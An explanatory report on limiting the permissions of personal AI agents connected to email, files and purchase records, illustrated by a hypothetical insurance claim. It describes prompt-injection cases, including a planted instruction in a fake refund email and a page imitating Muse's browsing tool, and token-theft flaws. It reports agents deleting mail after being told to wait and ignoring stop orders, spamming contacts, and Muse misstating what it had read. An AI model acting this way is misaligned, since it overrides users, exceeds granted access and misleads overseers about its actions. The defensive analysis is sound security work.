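# Permission scoping for personal AI agents with access to email, documents and purchase records

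## What does a personal agent receive when it is connected to email, files and purchase records?

A personal agent is an AI system that reads a person's accounts and takes actions in or through them on that person's behalf. While a chatbot can explain how to ask a shop for a refund, a personal agent can find the receipt, write to the shop and follow up a week later. To do this, it needs access to the accounts that hold the receipt and the correspondence. The link to each outside service, such as a mailbox or a file store, is called a connector.

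Several such agents reached a wide public in 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source program, went viral in January. According to Forbes' *Investitori su poludjeli za ovim AI asistentom*, it was presented as a way to run a user's digital life, given full access to their computer and accounts, but people without programming experience found it hard to set up cheaply and safely. Meta released Muse in the United States in September. Muse works from a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud and has its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on the user's behalf.

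OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September for paying ChatGPT users. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that more than 4,000 apps were available at launch. By December, RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail and Google Drive. Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from the San Francisco startup Spear Street Technology, communicates with users by text message. Its privacy policy allows access to the Gmail inbox, the calendar and the metadata of files and messages, according to OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* adds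 audio, location and screen data to the list.

Most of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the agents. A small independent test comes from Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, who tried a dot on his own paperwork. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news agency's retelling, reports that the dot helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding Newton's lease, checking budget documents and looking things up on city websites.

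### Ana's claim

Suppose an agent is preparing an insurance claim for Ana, whose dishwasher leaked and ruined her laptop. A receipt in her email shows that the laptop cost $1,400, and a later message from the shop records a partial refund of $200. Her insurance policy is a PDF in her file store. For simplicity, assume it pays the net purchase price minus a $500 deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears; real policies also deal with depreciation and exclusions. Ana is owed $1,400 − $200 − $500 = $700. An agent that found the receipt but missed the refund would claim $900.

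A user asks her agent to get an insurance claim paid. Her mailbox holds 40,000 messages, but the agent needs only three: the receipt, the refund notice and an email from the insurer with the claim number. It also needs one PDF and permission to email one address. It does not need permission to delete anything.

### Two ways into an account

The first way is delegated access, which usually runs on a standard called OAuth (Open Authorization). Suppose Ana connects Gmail. The agent's app sends her browser to a Google page, along with a list of the scopes it is requesting. A scope is a named permission, such as reading or sending mail. Ana signs in on Google's page, so the agent's maker never receives her password. Google then shows her a consent screen with the app's name and the scopes. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code, which the app's server exchanges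 for an access token. An access token lets software use a service within the granted scopes without the user's password. The agent attaches the token to each request, and Gmail rejects any request outside those scopes.

Access tokens expire quickly, often after about an hour. A second credential, the refresh token, can stay valid for months and lets the server get new access tokens without sending Ana back to the consent screen. This allows an agent to keep working when its user is away. According to Google's guide to Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated flows, the user gets a sign-in prompt the first time a step uses a service such as Gmail or Drive. From then on, the flow runs in the background, even when the user is not signed in.

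So Ana consents once, at the start, to a kind of operation, before anyone has looked for the three messages. The scope for reading Gmail covers all 40,000 messages.

An agent can access more than it fetches on a given day. When a user connects Gmail or Drive, OpenAI says, ChatGPT can access the information it needs for the user's supported requests, and if the user has turned on the Memory feature, some of that information may help personalise later answers. Most of the mailbox can therefore stay with Google until a search retrieves messages from it, although OpenAI notes that some connected apps copy and index content in advance to speed up responses. The Indian Express reports that an idle dot also does "proactive research" in the connected apps, in a read-only mode in which it cannot send messages or change content. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT may share relevant parts of the conversation,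 and relevant memories, with the app it is using.

The second way to connect an agent is credential sharing. Ana gives the agent her username and password, the agent enters them on the login page, and the service treats the login as hers. There is no consent screen or list of scopes. The agent can do anything Ana could do after logging in.

People let agents log in as them because many services offer no other form of access. Delegated access requires the service to run an API, an interface through which programs can request data, and many shops and insurers have none for outside agents. Instinct's developer trained its model to use a phone and a computer as a person would, and Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* notes that this lets it deal with services that lack an API. If Ana's insurer takes claims only through a customer website, her agent will probably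 have to log in as Ana.

The makers have tried to keep passwords hidden from the model. Meta keeps credentials in secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them, and Instinct has a compartment called Vault. A dot can sign in with logins that the user has saved in the password manager 1Password. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the password does not reach the AI model. This is useful because a model cannot leak a password it never received, but it does not limit what the agent can do in the session that the password opens. Xcelcor adds that the user approves the login once, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. According to Notebookcheck, the user cannot end that session from the website itself and has to use ChatGPT's browser settings.

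### Reading, drafting, sending and deleting

Delegated access separates kinds of action, but less finely than a user might expect. Google's guide lists the scopes that each step in an automated flow requires. The scopes for some common Gmail steps are below, excluding the technical scopes that trigger a flow.

| Step in the flow | Gmail scopes required |
|---|---|
| React to a new email | gmail.readonly |
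| Draft a reply | gmail.compose, gmail.readonly |
| Reply to an email | gmail.compose, gmail.readonly |
| Draft a new email | gmail.compose, gmail.send, gmail.readonly |
| Send a new email | gmail.compose, gmail.send, gmail.readonly |
| Star a message | gmail.modify, gmail.readonly |
| Archive or delete a message | gmail.modify, gmail.readonly |

Gmail has a separate read-only scope, and an app that holds only that scope cannot send mail, whatever its model outputs, because Gmail will reject the request. But a flow that drafts replies holds exactly the same scopes as one that sends them. If Ana tells her agent to prepare letters and leave the sending to her, the agent's own software has to enforce that, because Google's permission system will not. Starring and deleting a message also share their scopes, so an agent that can star messages can also delete the refund notice.

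The four actions also do different kinds of damage. A wrong draft wastes a moment of the user's attention. Ana can't take back a sent letter, and an insurer may treat it as her statement. Deletion can destroy the evidence for the claim, at least once the trash empties. Reading a mailbox is less safe than it looks, even though it leaves the contents unchanged.

### Why the three kinds of record differ

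Access to a user's mailbox can also give access to the user's other accounts. Most websites let a user who has forgotten a password request a reset link by email, and anyone who can read the mailbox can follow the link. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* (2026) explains that attackers commonly use this method once they control a victim's inbox. For that reason, OpenAI removes email recovery from ChatGPT accounts that enrol in its strictest security setting. An agent with read-only access to email and its own browser could request a reset link, follow it and enter accounts that the user never connected.

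A mailbox also contains messages written by other people. Ana's sister writes about a divorce and a colleague about an illness, and neither agreed to let an AI system read the email. Chris Franco, a New York entrepreneur who lets Muse and another agent comb through his Gmail, acknowledged in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data* that the agents learn about sensitive family matters. He considers the trade-off worthwhile, but he can't consent on behalf of the people who write to him.

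File stores receive less material than inboxes, but what they hold can be more sensitive. The folder with Ana's policy may sit beside tax returns, medical reports and a scan of her passport, and any one of these files can reveal more about her than a thousand newsletters would. The available permissions can also be broader than the task requires. Ana's agent needs to read one PDF, but Google's guide lists one set of scopes for all the AI steps in a flow, including summarising and extracting. That set includes the general Drive scope, which permits changing files as well as reading them.

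Purchase records are kept in several places and can reach an agent by three routes. The first is through emailed receipts, which an agent can read as soon as it has access to the mailbox. Franco's agents sort these receipts into a spreadsheet so that he can cancel subscriptions, and within ten minutes they had found a few he no longer used. A receipt usually names the item, which an insurer will want to see. But a refund normally arrives in a separate message, weeks later and perhaps under a different subject line, so a search that finds Ana's $1,400 purchase may miss her $200 refund.

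The second route is the shop account, which tends to show the order and the refund side by side and would give the agent the clearest answer to what Ana paid in the end. But the agent will often have to log in as Ana, and the same session may let it place orders with a stored card or change the delivery address. For some tasks the user wants the agent to have that wider power. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

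The third route is a bank or card feed, a stream of transactions that an intermediary such as Plaid passes from the bank to an app. The feed can be read-only. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan Chase customers can let an agent see data such as balances through Plaid, but that the bank blocks outside agents from paying bills or moving money. For Ana's claim, the feed would show the correct amounts, $1,400 paid to an electronics shop and $200 returned, but not that she bought a laptop. It would also show her pharmacy, rent and donation payments, which do not appear in the shop account.

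### Least privilege and prompt injection

Security engineers' standard answer to access this broad is the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access its present job requires. Google cites the principle for Workspace Studio, whose flows use only the minimum permissions for each action. How far the principle can limit access depends on how finely a service divides its permissions. In the table of Gmail scopes, the minimum scope for reading one receipt also allows an agent to read every message.

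The principle would matter even for an agent that never made mistakes of its own, because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a message, page or file and the agent mistakes it for instructions. As CBS News explains, the attacker only has to plant the instructions where the agent will come across them during a legitimate task. The attacker does not have to break into an account or install anything. A language model takes in its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. 1Password reviewed an attack scenario in which such untrusted content steers an AI assistant in the browser. If the user has left the 1Password extension unlocked, the assistant may be able to make it fill in saved logins on matching sites.

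The mailbox is the most exposed of the three kinds of record because anyone who knows Ana's address can put text into it. The agent may read that text before she asks for anything, since ChatGPT users can set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. A stranger could send her a message headed "Laptop refund" with a hidden instruction for the agent to forward her insurance papers to another address. A search for the refund could well return that message along with the genuine one.

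How much harm follows depends on the agent's other permissions. If it could read only three messages and write only to the insurer, it could disclose little, and only to the insurer. With the ordinary scopes for reading and sending Gmail, it could search all 40,000 messages and write to anyone.

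## What has gone wrong inside users' accounts?

A hidden instruction, like the one in the fake refund email to Ana, is only one way for an agent to cause damage. The failures that users, journalists and security researchers documented in 2026 fall into four groups by cause. An agent can make a mistake with access its user gave it, or read things its user never meant it to. An attacker can steal the credential that controls the agent, or deceive the agent with a web page or a message.

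Which safeguard would have helped depends on the cause. Suppose Ana's insurance papers reach a stranger. If her agent confused two email addresses, a fixed list of recipients would have prevented the mistake. If malware stole the agent's access token, she needs to cancel the token quickly. If the agent had permissions she didn't know about, she first has to find out what they are.

The evidence varies in strength. A few users have described real damage to their own accounts. Security researchers have shown that certain attacks work under test conditions, but not that anyone has been harmed by them. In one well-known case, the company denies what a single user reported.

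These cases don't show how often agents harm users. That would require knowing how many people connected an account and how many of them came to harm. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, but downloads don't show how many people connected an account. Without the missing figures, the cases aren't enough to establish whether Muse is safer than OpenClaw, which of the four causes is the most common, or whether harm is rare. Most of the cases involve Muse, but this may be as much because it is popular and Meta rewards people for finding flaws as because of its security. The people who report failures also tend to be engineers, technology writers and security researchers, who are more likely than other users to notice a fault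 and publish it. Ana, for example, may never find out if her agent overlooks her refund.

### The agent's own error

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She told it not to do anything until she approved, but it started deleting her mail anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her account, along with a screenshot of her attempts to stop the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent went on running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working.

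Yue believes the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the agent's software condenses the earlier part into a summary, and the model continues from there. The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The diagnosis is her own, though it fits the difference between the two inboxes. If it is correct, more testing on the small inbox would not have revealed the problem.

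The screenshot supports her account of the deletions, though it does not show how much mail she could still recover from the trash.

Yue's instruction was a sentence in the conversation and did not change the agent's access to her account. Once the sentence was gone, the agent could still delete mail. If it had held only Gmail's read-only scope, Gmail would have rejected the delete commands. Her attempts to stop the agent had a similar weakness because they were also messages, which worked only if the model followed them. A stop control that cuts off the agent's access works whether or not the model follows instructions.

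Ana could run into the same problem. If she asks her agent to search 40,000 messages and to wait before writing to the insurer, the search may return so much text that the request to wait drops out of the agent's context.

At the end of January, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd says the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

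The cause is less clear than in Yue's case. Either a model that misinterpreted its task or a fault in the software connecting it to iMessage could produce such a flood. The news digest needed only one recipient, Boyd, but access to iMessage let the agent write to other people. A cap on recipients or on messages per hour would have limited the damage in either case.

### Access that the user says he never gave

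On 19 September 2026, Jason Aten, who writes about technology for Inc., received a notification from Meta's AI agent Muse suggesting an article idea drawn from a private conversation in Apple's Messages app. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten had been telling a podcast cohost why he would stick with last year's iPhone instead of getting the new iPhone 18 Pro. The notification also mentioned an editor's message about a Monday deadline, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. Aten says he had never allowed Muse to read his messages.

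When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it answered that the Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the context to the iPhone app. It also denied having access to his chat history. Aten doubted that notification previews could explain so much detail. On his Mac, he found that Muse's sync of the Messages database had reached row 187,462, which he took to mean that it had synced thousands of items from his message history. However, a program can reach a late row without reading all the earlier ones. The record also does not show how Muse got access.

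Meta denies that Muse read the messages without permission. On 30 September its spokesman Andy Stone said that the Messages connector is optional and works only after the user grants Full Disk Access in macOS and then enables the connector in Muse. Meta says even a software bug could not bypass the macOS permission. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, acknowledged that Muse had described its access incorrectly and that notification banners were not the real source, but he did not concede that the access was unauthorised. Aten counters that Full Disk Access was off on his Mac and that Muse did not appear in the relevant macOS list.

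An outside developer's test supports Meta on the technical point. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without the sandbox that confines many Mac apps. macOS refused to let it read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. When he tried to go through Terminal, which might already have had that permission, macOS displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. He is fairly confident that Muse does not read the database without permission. But he ran the test on his own machine, so it can't establish which settings were in force on Aten's. Aten may have granted the permission and forgotten it, or misread the sync record. Centrum.cz also leaves open the possibility of an interface error or a real bug.

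Reuters later found that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had read users' messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without their knowledge. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, although she had not given it access to other apps. The reporters reproduced the behaviour with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On Android, Muse read the messages through its permission to view notifications, which it had received during setup. On a Mac, it used screenshots and accessibility tools. The iPhone blocked such requests, and Apple has since released an update that closes the loophole.

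Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts called the examples isolated cases. Some employees had also complained of purchases they never made and bank balances that weren't theirs. Roberts said many of the situations were hallucinations and that Meta had fixed the problem. Reuters could not determine whether Muse had passed on other people's data or invented it.

The Signal finding is stronger evidence than Aten's experience because several people reproduced it. It does not explain what happened to him, since his evidence concerned the Messages database, but it shows that an agent on a Mac can reach private messages through permissions other than Full Disk Access. If Ana lets her agent see her phone's notifications to spot the insurer's reply, the agent may also see previews of messages from her family.

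Users can't reliably find out what an agent has read by asking it. According to Meta, Muse gave Aten a wrong answer. A user in his position needs a record that the operating system or the connected service keeps independently of the model.

### Stolen passes

On 21 September, two days after Aten's notification, Patrick Wardle, founder of the Mac security organisation Objective-See, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. To use it, an attacker first had to get a malicious program running on the victim's Mac. According to Infobae's *Meta corrigió de urgencia una falla crítica en Muse* (2026), that program could then change an internal setting without asking for special permission or triggering a warning. The change let the attacker receive the user's voice dictation and capture the user's Muse session token.

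With the token, the attacker could use Muse with all the permissions the user had granted. According to Infobae, these could include access to files, the calendar, email and WhatsApp. Columbus reports that Wardle demonstrated a hijacked session that obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a Bluetooth scan on it.

Malware on a Mac is a serious problem even without an agent, and Singleton stressed that the flaw alone did not allow remote attacks. But Wardle pointed out that attackers can trick people into running the malware themselves. In a method called ClickFix, the attacker persuades someone to paste a harmful command into Terminal, supposedly to fix a technical problem.

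Meta fixed the flaw within a day by removing the setting from the released version of the app, and Wardle confirmed on 22 September that the fix worked. His disclosure showed that the flaw existed but did not establish that criminals had used it.

Wardle's attack worked without breaking into Muse's secure credential storage. A process called Sentinel inserts the real token for a connected service when a request leaves the user's cloud machine. An attacker who can give Muse instructions therefore does not need Ana's Gmail token, because he can have Muse read her mail. But if her agent could write only to the insurer, he could not use it to write to anyone else.

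Meta also pays outside researchers to report flaws in Muse. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* covers the company's disclosure of 2 November, by which time the programme had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions. Meta described five of them in detail:

| Finding | Award | What the attacker needed | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
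| Faulty authentication on test machines | $300,000 | An outside connection to the service | Reading conversations and access tokens |
| Web page imitating messages from Muse's browsing tool | $90,000 | A malicious page that Muse visits | Actions that Muse's safeguards should have blocked |
| Gap in an email filter | $90,000 | Specially formatted text | Exposing one-time passcodes that the filter should have hidden |
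| Flaw in the Android app | $50,000 | A malicious app on the phone | Opening the attacker's page with special privileges, and possibly taking credentials |
| Flaw in the Mac app's updater | $1,000 | Access to the computer | Running code with the app's privileges |

The largest award, like Wardle's disclosure, concerned tokens. About four months before Muse launched, a researcher gained access to conversations and tokens on machines that Meta's employees and engineers, not customers, were using to test it. Meta says it shut down the service and fixed the fault. It has not disclosed how many machines the flaw exposed, what the tokens allowed or whether it revoked them.

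The email filter matters because one-time login codes, like password-reset links, can open accounts that the user never connected.

The 64 findings are flaws that researchers reported, not 64 incidents, and a single flaw could affect every user or none. Meta described only five of them, which isn't enough to show which type is most common among the other 59. A count of bounty awards also doesn't measure other kinds of exposure. eWEEK reports separately that Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable.

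Some flaws are outside the user's control. Several weeks before Muse launched, Meta's engineers found vulnerabilities in the software that separates the agent's virtual machines from each other and from Meta's own systems. According to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*, which retells reporting by 404 Media, at least one of them could have let an ordinary Muse user reach confidential Meta databases. Meta fixed the problems before the launch, but a source at the company described the fix as hasty and insufficiently thought out. Ana can't inspect this software, so she can only reduce the amount of her data an attacker could reach if it failed.

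### Deception by content

Of the five findings, the $90,000 web page is the clearest case of prompt injection. The page imitated the messages that Muse receives from its own browsing tool, and Muse acted on the fake messages as if they were genuine. Meta says its classifiers, programs that screen content for attacks, now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it. eWEEK notes that the disclosure includes no independent check of this result and no figure for how often the classifiers flag harmless pages. Detecting those variations also doesn't show how Muse would handle a different kind of attack.

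In another case, the attack would need the user's help. An outside researcher found a flaw in Meta's Muse that could give an attacker access to a user's cloud machine, including emails and files. The Information reported this after seeing an internal Meta document, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found*. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the attacker would have to trick the user into asking Muse to summarise or process a link to a malicious page, and the user would then have to press "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta later lowered its severity rating for the flaw, saying it had initially misclassified it.

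Meta responded by making the warning more prominent. This may help, but the user still has to decide, and they have just asked Muse to open the page and probably want to see the result. If Ana asked her agent to summarise a page that claimed to explain her insurer's refund rules, she would have an obvious reason to press "allow".

The security firm NebuSec found an attack that did not need the user's approval. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the researchers had Muse export a malicious web page as a document, and a weakness in the export process let the page run code in the agent's workspace. The researchers could then alter the user's conversations and stored memories or copy them to an outside server. They also exploited further flaws in the underlying Linux operating system to take control of the user's whole cloud machine, which gave them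 the stored login credentials and a way past Sentinel.

The researchers worked in a contained environment and did not reach other users' machines. They say Meta fixed all the flaws before they published, and TechRadar reports no evidence that anyone had exploited them against real users. Sada El-Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* notes, however, that Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes, and that the findings did not show whether anyone had accessed users' data before then.

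NebuSec's attack began with a web page, as prompt injection often does, but it exploited ordinary software flaws when Muse processed the page. A model that never treated a page's text as instructions could still have exported the page. Preventing this kind of attack depends on patching the software and isolating the place where the agent opens files. The imitation of the browsing tool, by contrast, worked by misleading the model.

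Altered memories could also do harm after the original flaw was fixed. Suppose an attacker had replaced the insurer's email address in Ana's agent's notes. The agent could send her policy and receipts to the attacker weeks after Meta fixed the software, unless a separate control let it send them only to the insurer's real address.

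## Can permission be cut down to a single task?

Gmail has no scope that would let Ana's agent email only her insurer. Scopes specify a kind of action but not the messages, recipients or amounts involved. The table lists the main scopes for Gmail, Google Drive and Microsoft Graph, the interface apps use to access Outlook mail and OneDrive files.

| Service | Scope | What an app can do with it |
|---|---|---|
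| Gmail | gmail.readonly | Read every message |
| Gmail | gmail.send | Send mail to anyone |
| Gmail | gmail.modify | Read, send, label, archive and trash any message |
| Google Drive | drive.readonly | Read every file |
| Google Drive | drive | Read, change, create and delete every file |
| Google Drive | drive.file | Read and change only files that the user opens with the app or that the app creates |
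| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Read | Read every message in the user's mailbox |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.ReadWrite | Read, create, change and delete messages, but not send them |
| Microsoft Graph | Mail.Send | Send mail to anyone |
| Microsoft Graph | Files.Read | Read every file the user owns |

Of these, only drive.file can limit access to individual files. Ana could use it to share her policy PDF with the agent but not her tax returns or passport scan. None of the mail scopes lets her select individual emails.

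Most apps hold more access than they use. Li, Tian and Jin (2026), in *OAuthHub*, examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts and judged that 50 of them requested more than their functions needed. They then looked more closely at 11 apps chosen at random, reading the source code where it was public and monitoring the apps' traffic where it was not. All 11 held more than they needed. Seven of them work with email or Drive:

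| App | Access it holds | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uber Travel | All email and email settings | Flight details |
| WellyBox | All email and email settings | Receipt attachments |
| TripIt | All email and email settings | Travel and lodging details |
| Notability | Read, change, create and delete all Drive files | The same, for its own files only |
| Slack's Drive add-on | Read, change, create and delete all Drive files | Create files or change who can see them |
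| Zotero's Google Docs add-on | Read, change, create and delete all Drive files | Edit files and see the citations in them |
| Canvas | Read, change, create and delete all Drive files | Read files |

Zoom and Doodle could edit events on all of a user's calendars, and WordPress and a Lenovo photo frame could view a user's whole photo library. WellyBox is closest to Ana's case because it searches users' email for receipts so they can claim expenses.

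The developers are only partly to blame. Gmail has no scope for receipt attachments, so WellyBox has to ask for everything, but Canvas only reads files and could have asked for drive.readonly. The comparison depends on the researchers' judgment of what each app needs, and for closed-source apps they could see only the data that reached the browser or phone.

### The permission that Ana's claim needs

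A task-scoped permission for the claim would fit in two sentences: "Until 31 January, the agent may read these three messages and this PDF, and may send email to the insurer's claims address. It may do nothing else in Gmail or Drive." The alternative is to grant the scopes an agent would ordinarily need for the same work.

| | Task-scoped permission | gmail.readonly, gmail.send and drive |
|---|---|---|
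| Messages it can read | The receipt, the refund notice and the insurer's email | All 40,000, plus new ones as they arrive |
| Files it can read | The policy PDF | Everything in Drive |
| Files it can change or delete | None | Everything in Drive |
| People it can write to | The insurer's claims address | Anyone |
| When it ends | 31 January | When Ana withdraws it, or after long disuse |

The last row matters because few grants end on their own. Li and colleagues found that most services cancel an app's access only after the app has not used it for six months, and a few never do. An agent that checks Ana's mail every day would never be inactive long enough to lose access this way.

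The narrow permission would keep the agent from seeing the fake "Laptop refund" email, which is not one of the three messages. But the permission would not stop the agent from claiming $900 instead of $700, because it doesn't control what the agent writes.

The expiry date has a limit too, because an agent can keep information after its permission to read it ends (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*). After 31 January the agent can't open the receipt again, but the contents may still be in its conversation or memory.

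### Choosing among the scopes that exist

The least disruptive fix is to keep the services' existing scopes and pick the smallest set that is enough for the task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this without using a language model to judge what is necessary.

MiniScope starts from each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that allow each operation. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to carry out. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows:

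minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), with at least one chosen scope for every operation in the plan

Here x(s) is 1 if the solver chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't. For Ana's claim, the plan would include searching mail, reading messages and sending one. The single scope gmail.modify covers all of that, but it also lets the agent archive and trash messages. Together, gmail.readonly and gmail.send allow fewer operations, so the solver should choose them instead.

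MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope she has not already granted. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks each operation before passing it to the service.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten real services, using requests written by a language model. The extra checks added 1–6% to the time a task took. When the researchers asked language models to choose the scopes instead, three leading commercial models matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases and two open models in 20–34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they usually granted too much access. Scope names are sometimes misleading, too. In the hierarchy that Zhu and colleagues reconstructed, Mail.Read is not a smaller version of Mail.ReadWrite, despite its name.

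They also ran the solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six that requested more access than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as having read-only functions, but it requested scopes that allowed it to change and delete mail. Those scopes covered 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough. The companies could fix such cases immediately because the narrower scopes already exist.

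MiniScope would stop Ana's agent from deleting the refund notice. The agent could still read all 40,000 messages and write to anyone, because the solver can't choose a scope that Gmail doesn't offer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a later version could also check each message's recipient, but they left this out because they feared that detailed questions would overwhelm users.

A system can also choose permissions before the agent has a plan. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading email or sending it outside the company. The agent receives a permission only if the model predicts it, the employee's department normally has it, and it doesn't form a combination that company policy forbids.

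Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and measured how much of the total risk each safeguard removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions every time. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9%. Adding the prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%, and the rules against combinations added nothing further. The test used 100 tasks from a fictional company, so the figure may not carry over to people's private accounts. The figure also counts wrongly withheld permissions as removed risk, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The system withheld at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks.

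### Filtering the data before the app sees it

OAuthHub narrows access to individual items by placing a program on the user's own phone or computer, between Google and the app. The program holds the broad Gmail permission, fetches the mail and passes on only the part the app has declared it needs.

The developer declares the access as a chain of simple steps. For Uber, the program pulls the user's mail from Gmail, keeps the messages with flight information, extracts the dates and sends only those to Uber. The user sees the chain before approving it and can preview the data that will leave her device. Filters can also limit changes, for instance by letting a note-taking app save files in only one Drive folder.

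To test this, Li and colleagues asked 18 computer science students to write filters for four common tasks, then ran the filters on the researchers' own data. A filter for finding receipts, which is WellyBox's job, withheld 96% of 500 emails and over 99.9% of the data. The students finished in 9.1 minutes on average, compared with 18.0 minutes using Google's ordinary tools. Routing requests through the user's device added about 0.2 seconds per request on a computer and 0.8 seconds on a phone.

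If Ana's mailbox resembled the researchers', a filter that matched any receipt would still let through 4% of her 40,000 messages, or 1,600. A filter for the claim could specify the shop and the insurer and let through far fewer.

The design assumes that an app knows in advance what it will look for and when. Li and colleagues examined 218 apps, and all but six needed data only at setup, on a schedule or when the user did something. Those apps have fixed jobs, but a personal agent may handle an insurance claim on Monday and a school trip on Tuesday, and someone would have to write a new filter for each. The program also has to be running when the agent needs data. Anyone who takes control of the device may be able to use the broad Gmail permission stored there.

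### Turning the request into a permission

None of these systems decides whether a particular email should go to a particular address. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that tries to do this by deriving the permission from the user's request.

In PAuth's main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. An ordinary scope would let the agent transfer any amount to anyone. Under PAuth, the user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't alter it, and the agent forwards it to both banks. Each bank uses its own language model to translate the request into a short piece of code, from which ordinary software works out the calls the bank should expect. Chase should expect one transfer, to Citi, for a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports.

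Citi signs the balance it returns, say $1,200, and the agent attaches the signed figure to its payment request, so Chase doesn't have to trust the agent about the balance. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent asks to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user whether to allow it.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. When the researchers spelled out every detail in the request, all 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. With less careful wording, only 71 did. The requests for the other 29 left out a detail or referred to one in a file. For example, "Please check and update my rent payment for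 the next month" doesn't include the new rent.

The result is impressive in this test, but the tasks suited the method because they were mostly clear and the agent had every tool it needed. Sharma and colleagues also assume that users review each request carefully before signing it, and every company involved can read the full text.

Ana's claim would be harder for PAuth to handle. If she asked her agent to email the insurer and claim $700, Gmail could in principle check the recipient. But if she asked it to claim whatever her policy pays, the agent would have to find $1,400 in one email, $200 in another and the deductible in a PDF. PAuth treats a value that a language model extracts from a document as unpredictable, so it would stop and ask her. The agent could avoid the interruption by reading the documents first and giving Ana a new request to sign, with $700 and the insurer's address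 highlighted.

### When several permissions are equally small

MiniScope's solver always returns an answer, but other answers may be just as good. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables and generated tasks from how they group operations. For 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, at least two different sets of permissions were each enough for the task and could not be trimmed. The same was true of 3.2% of comparable Google tasks.

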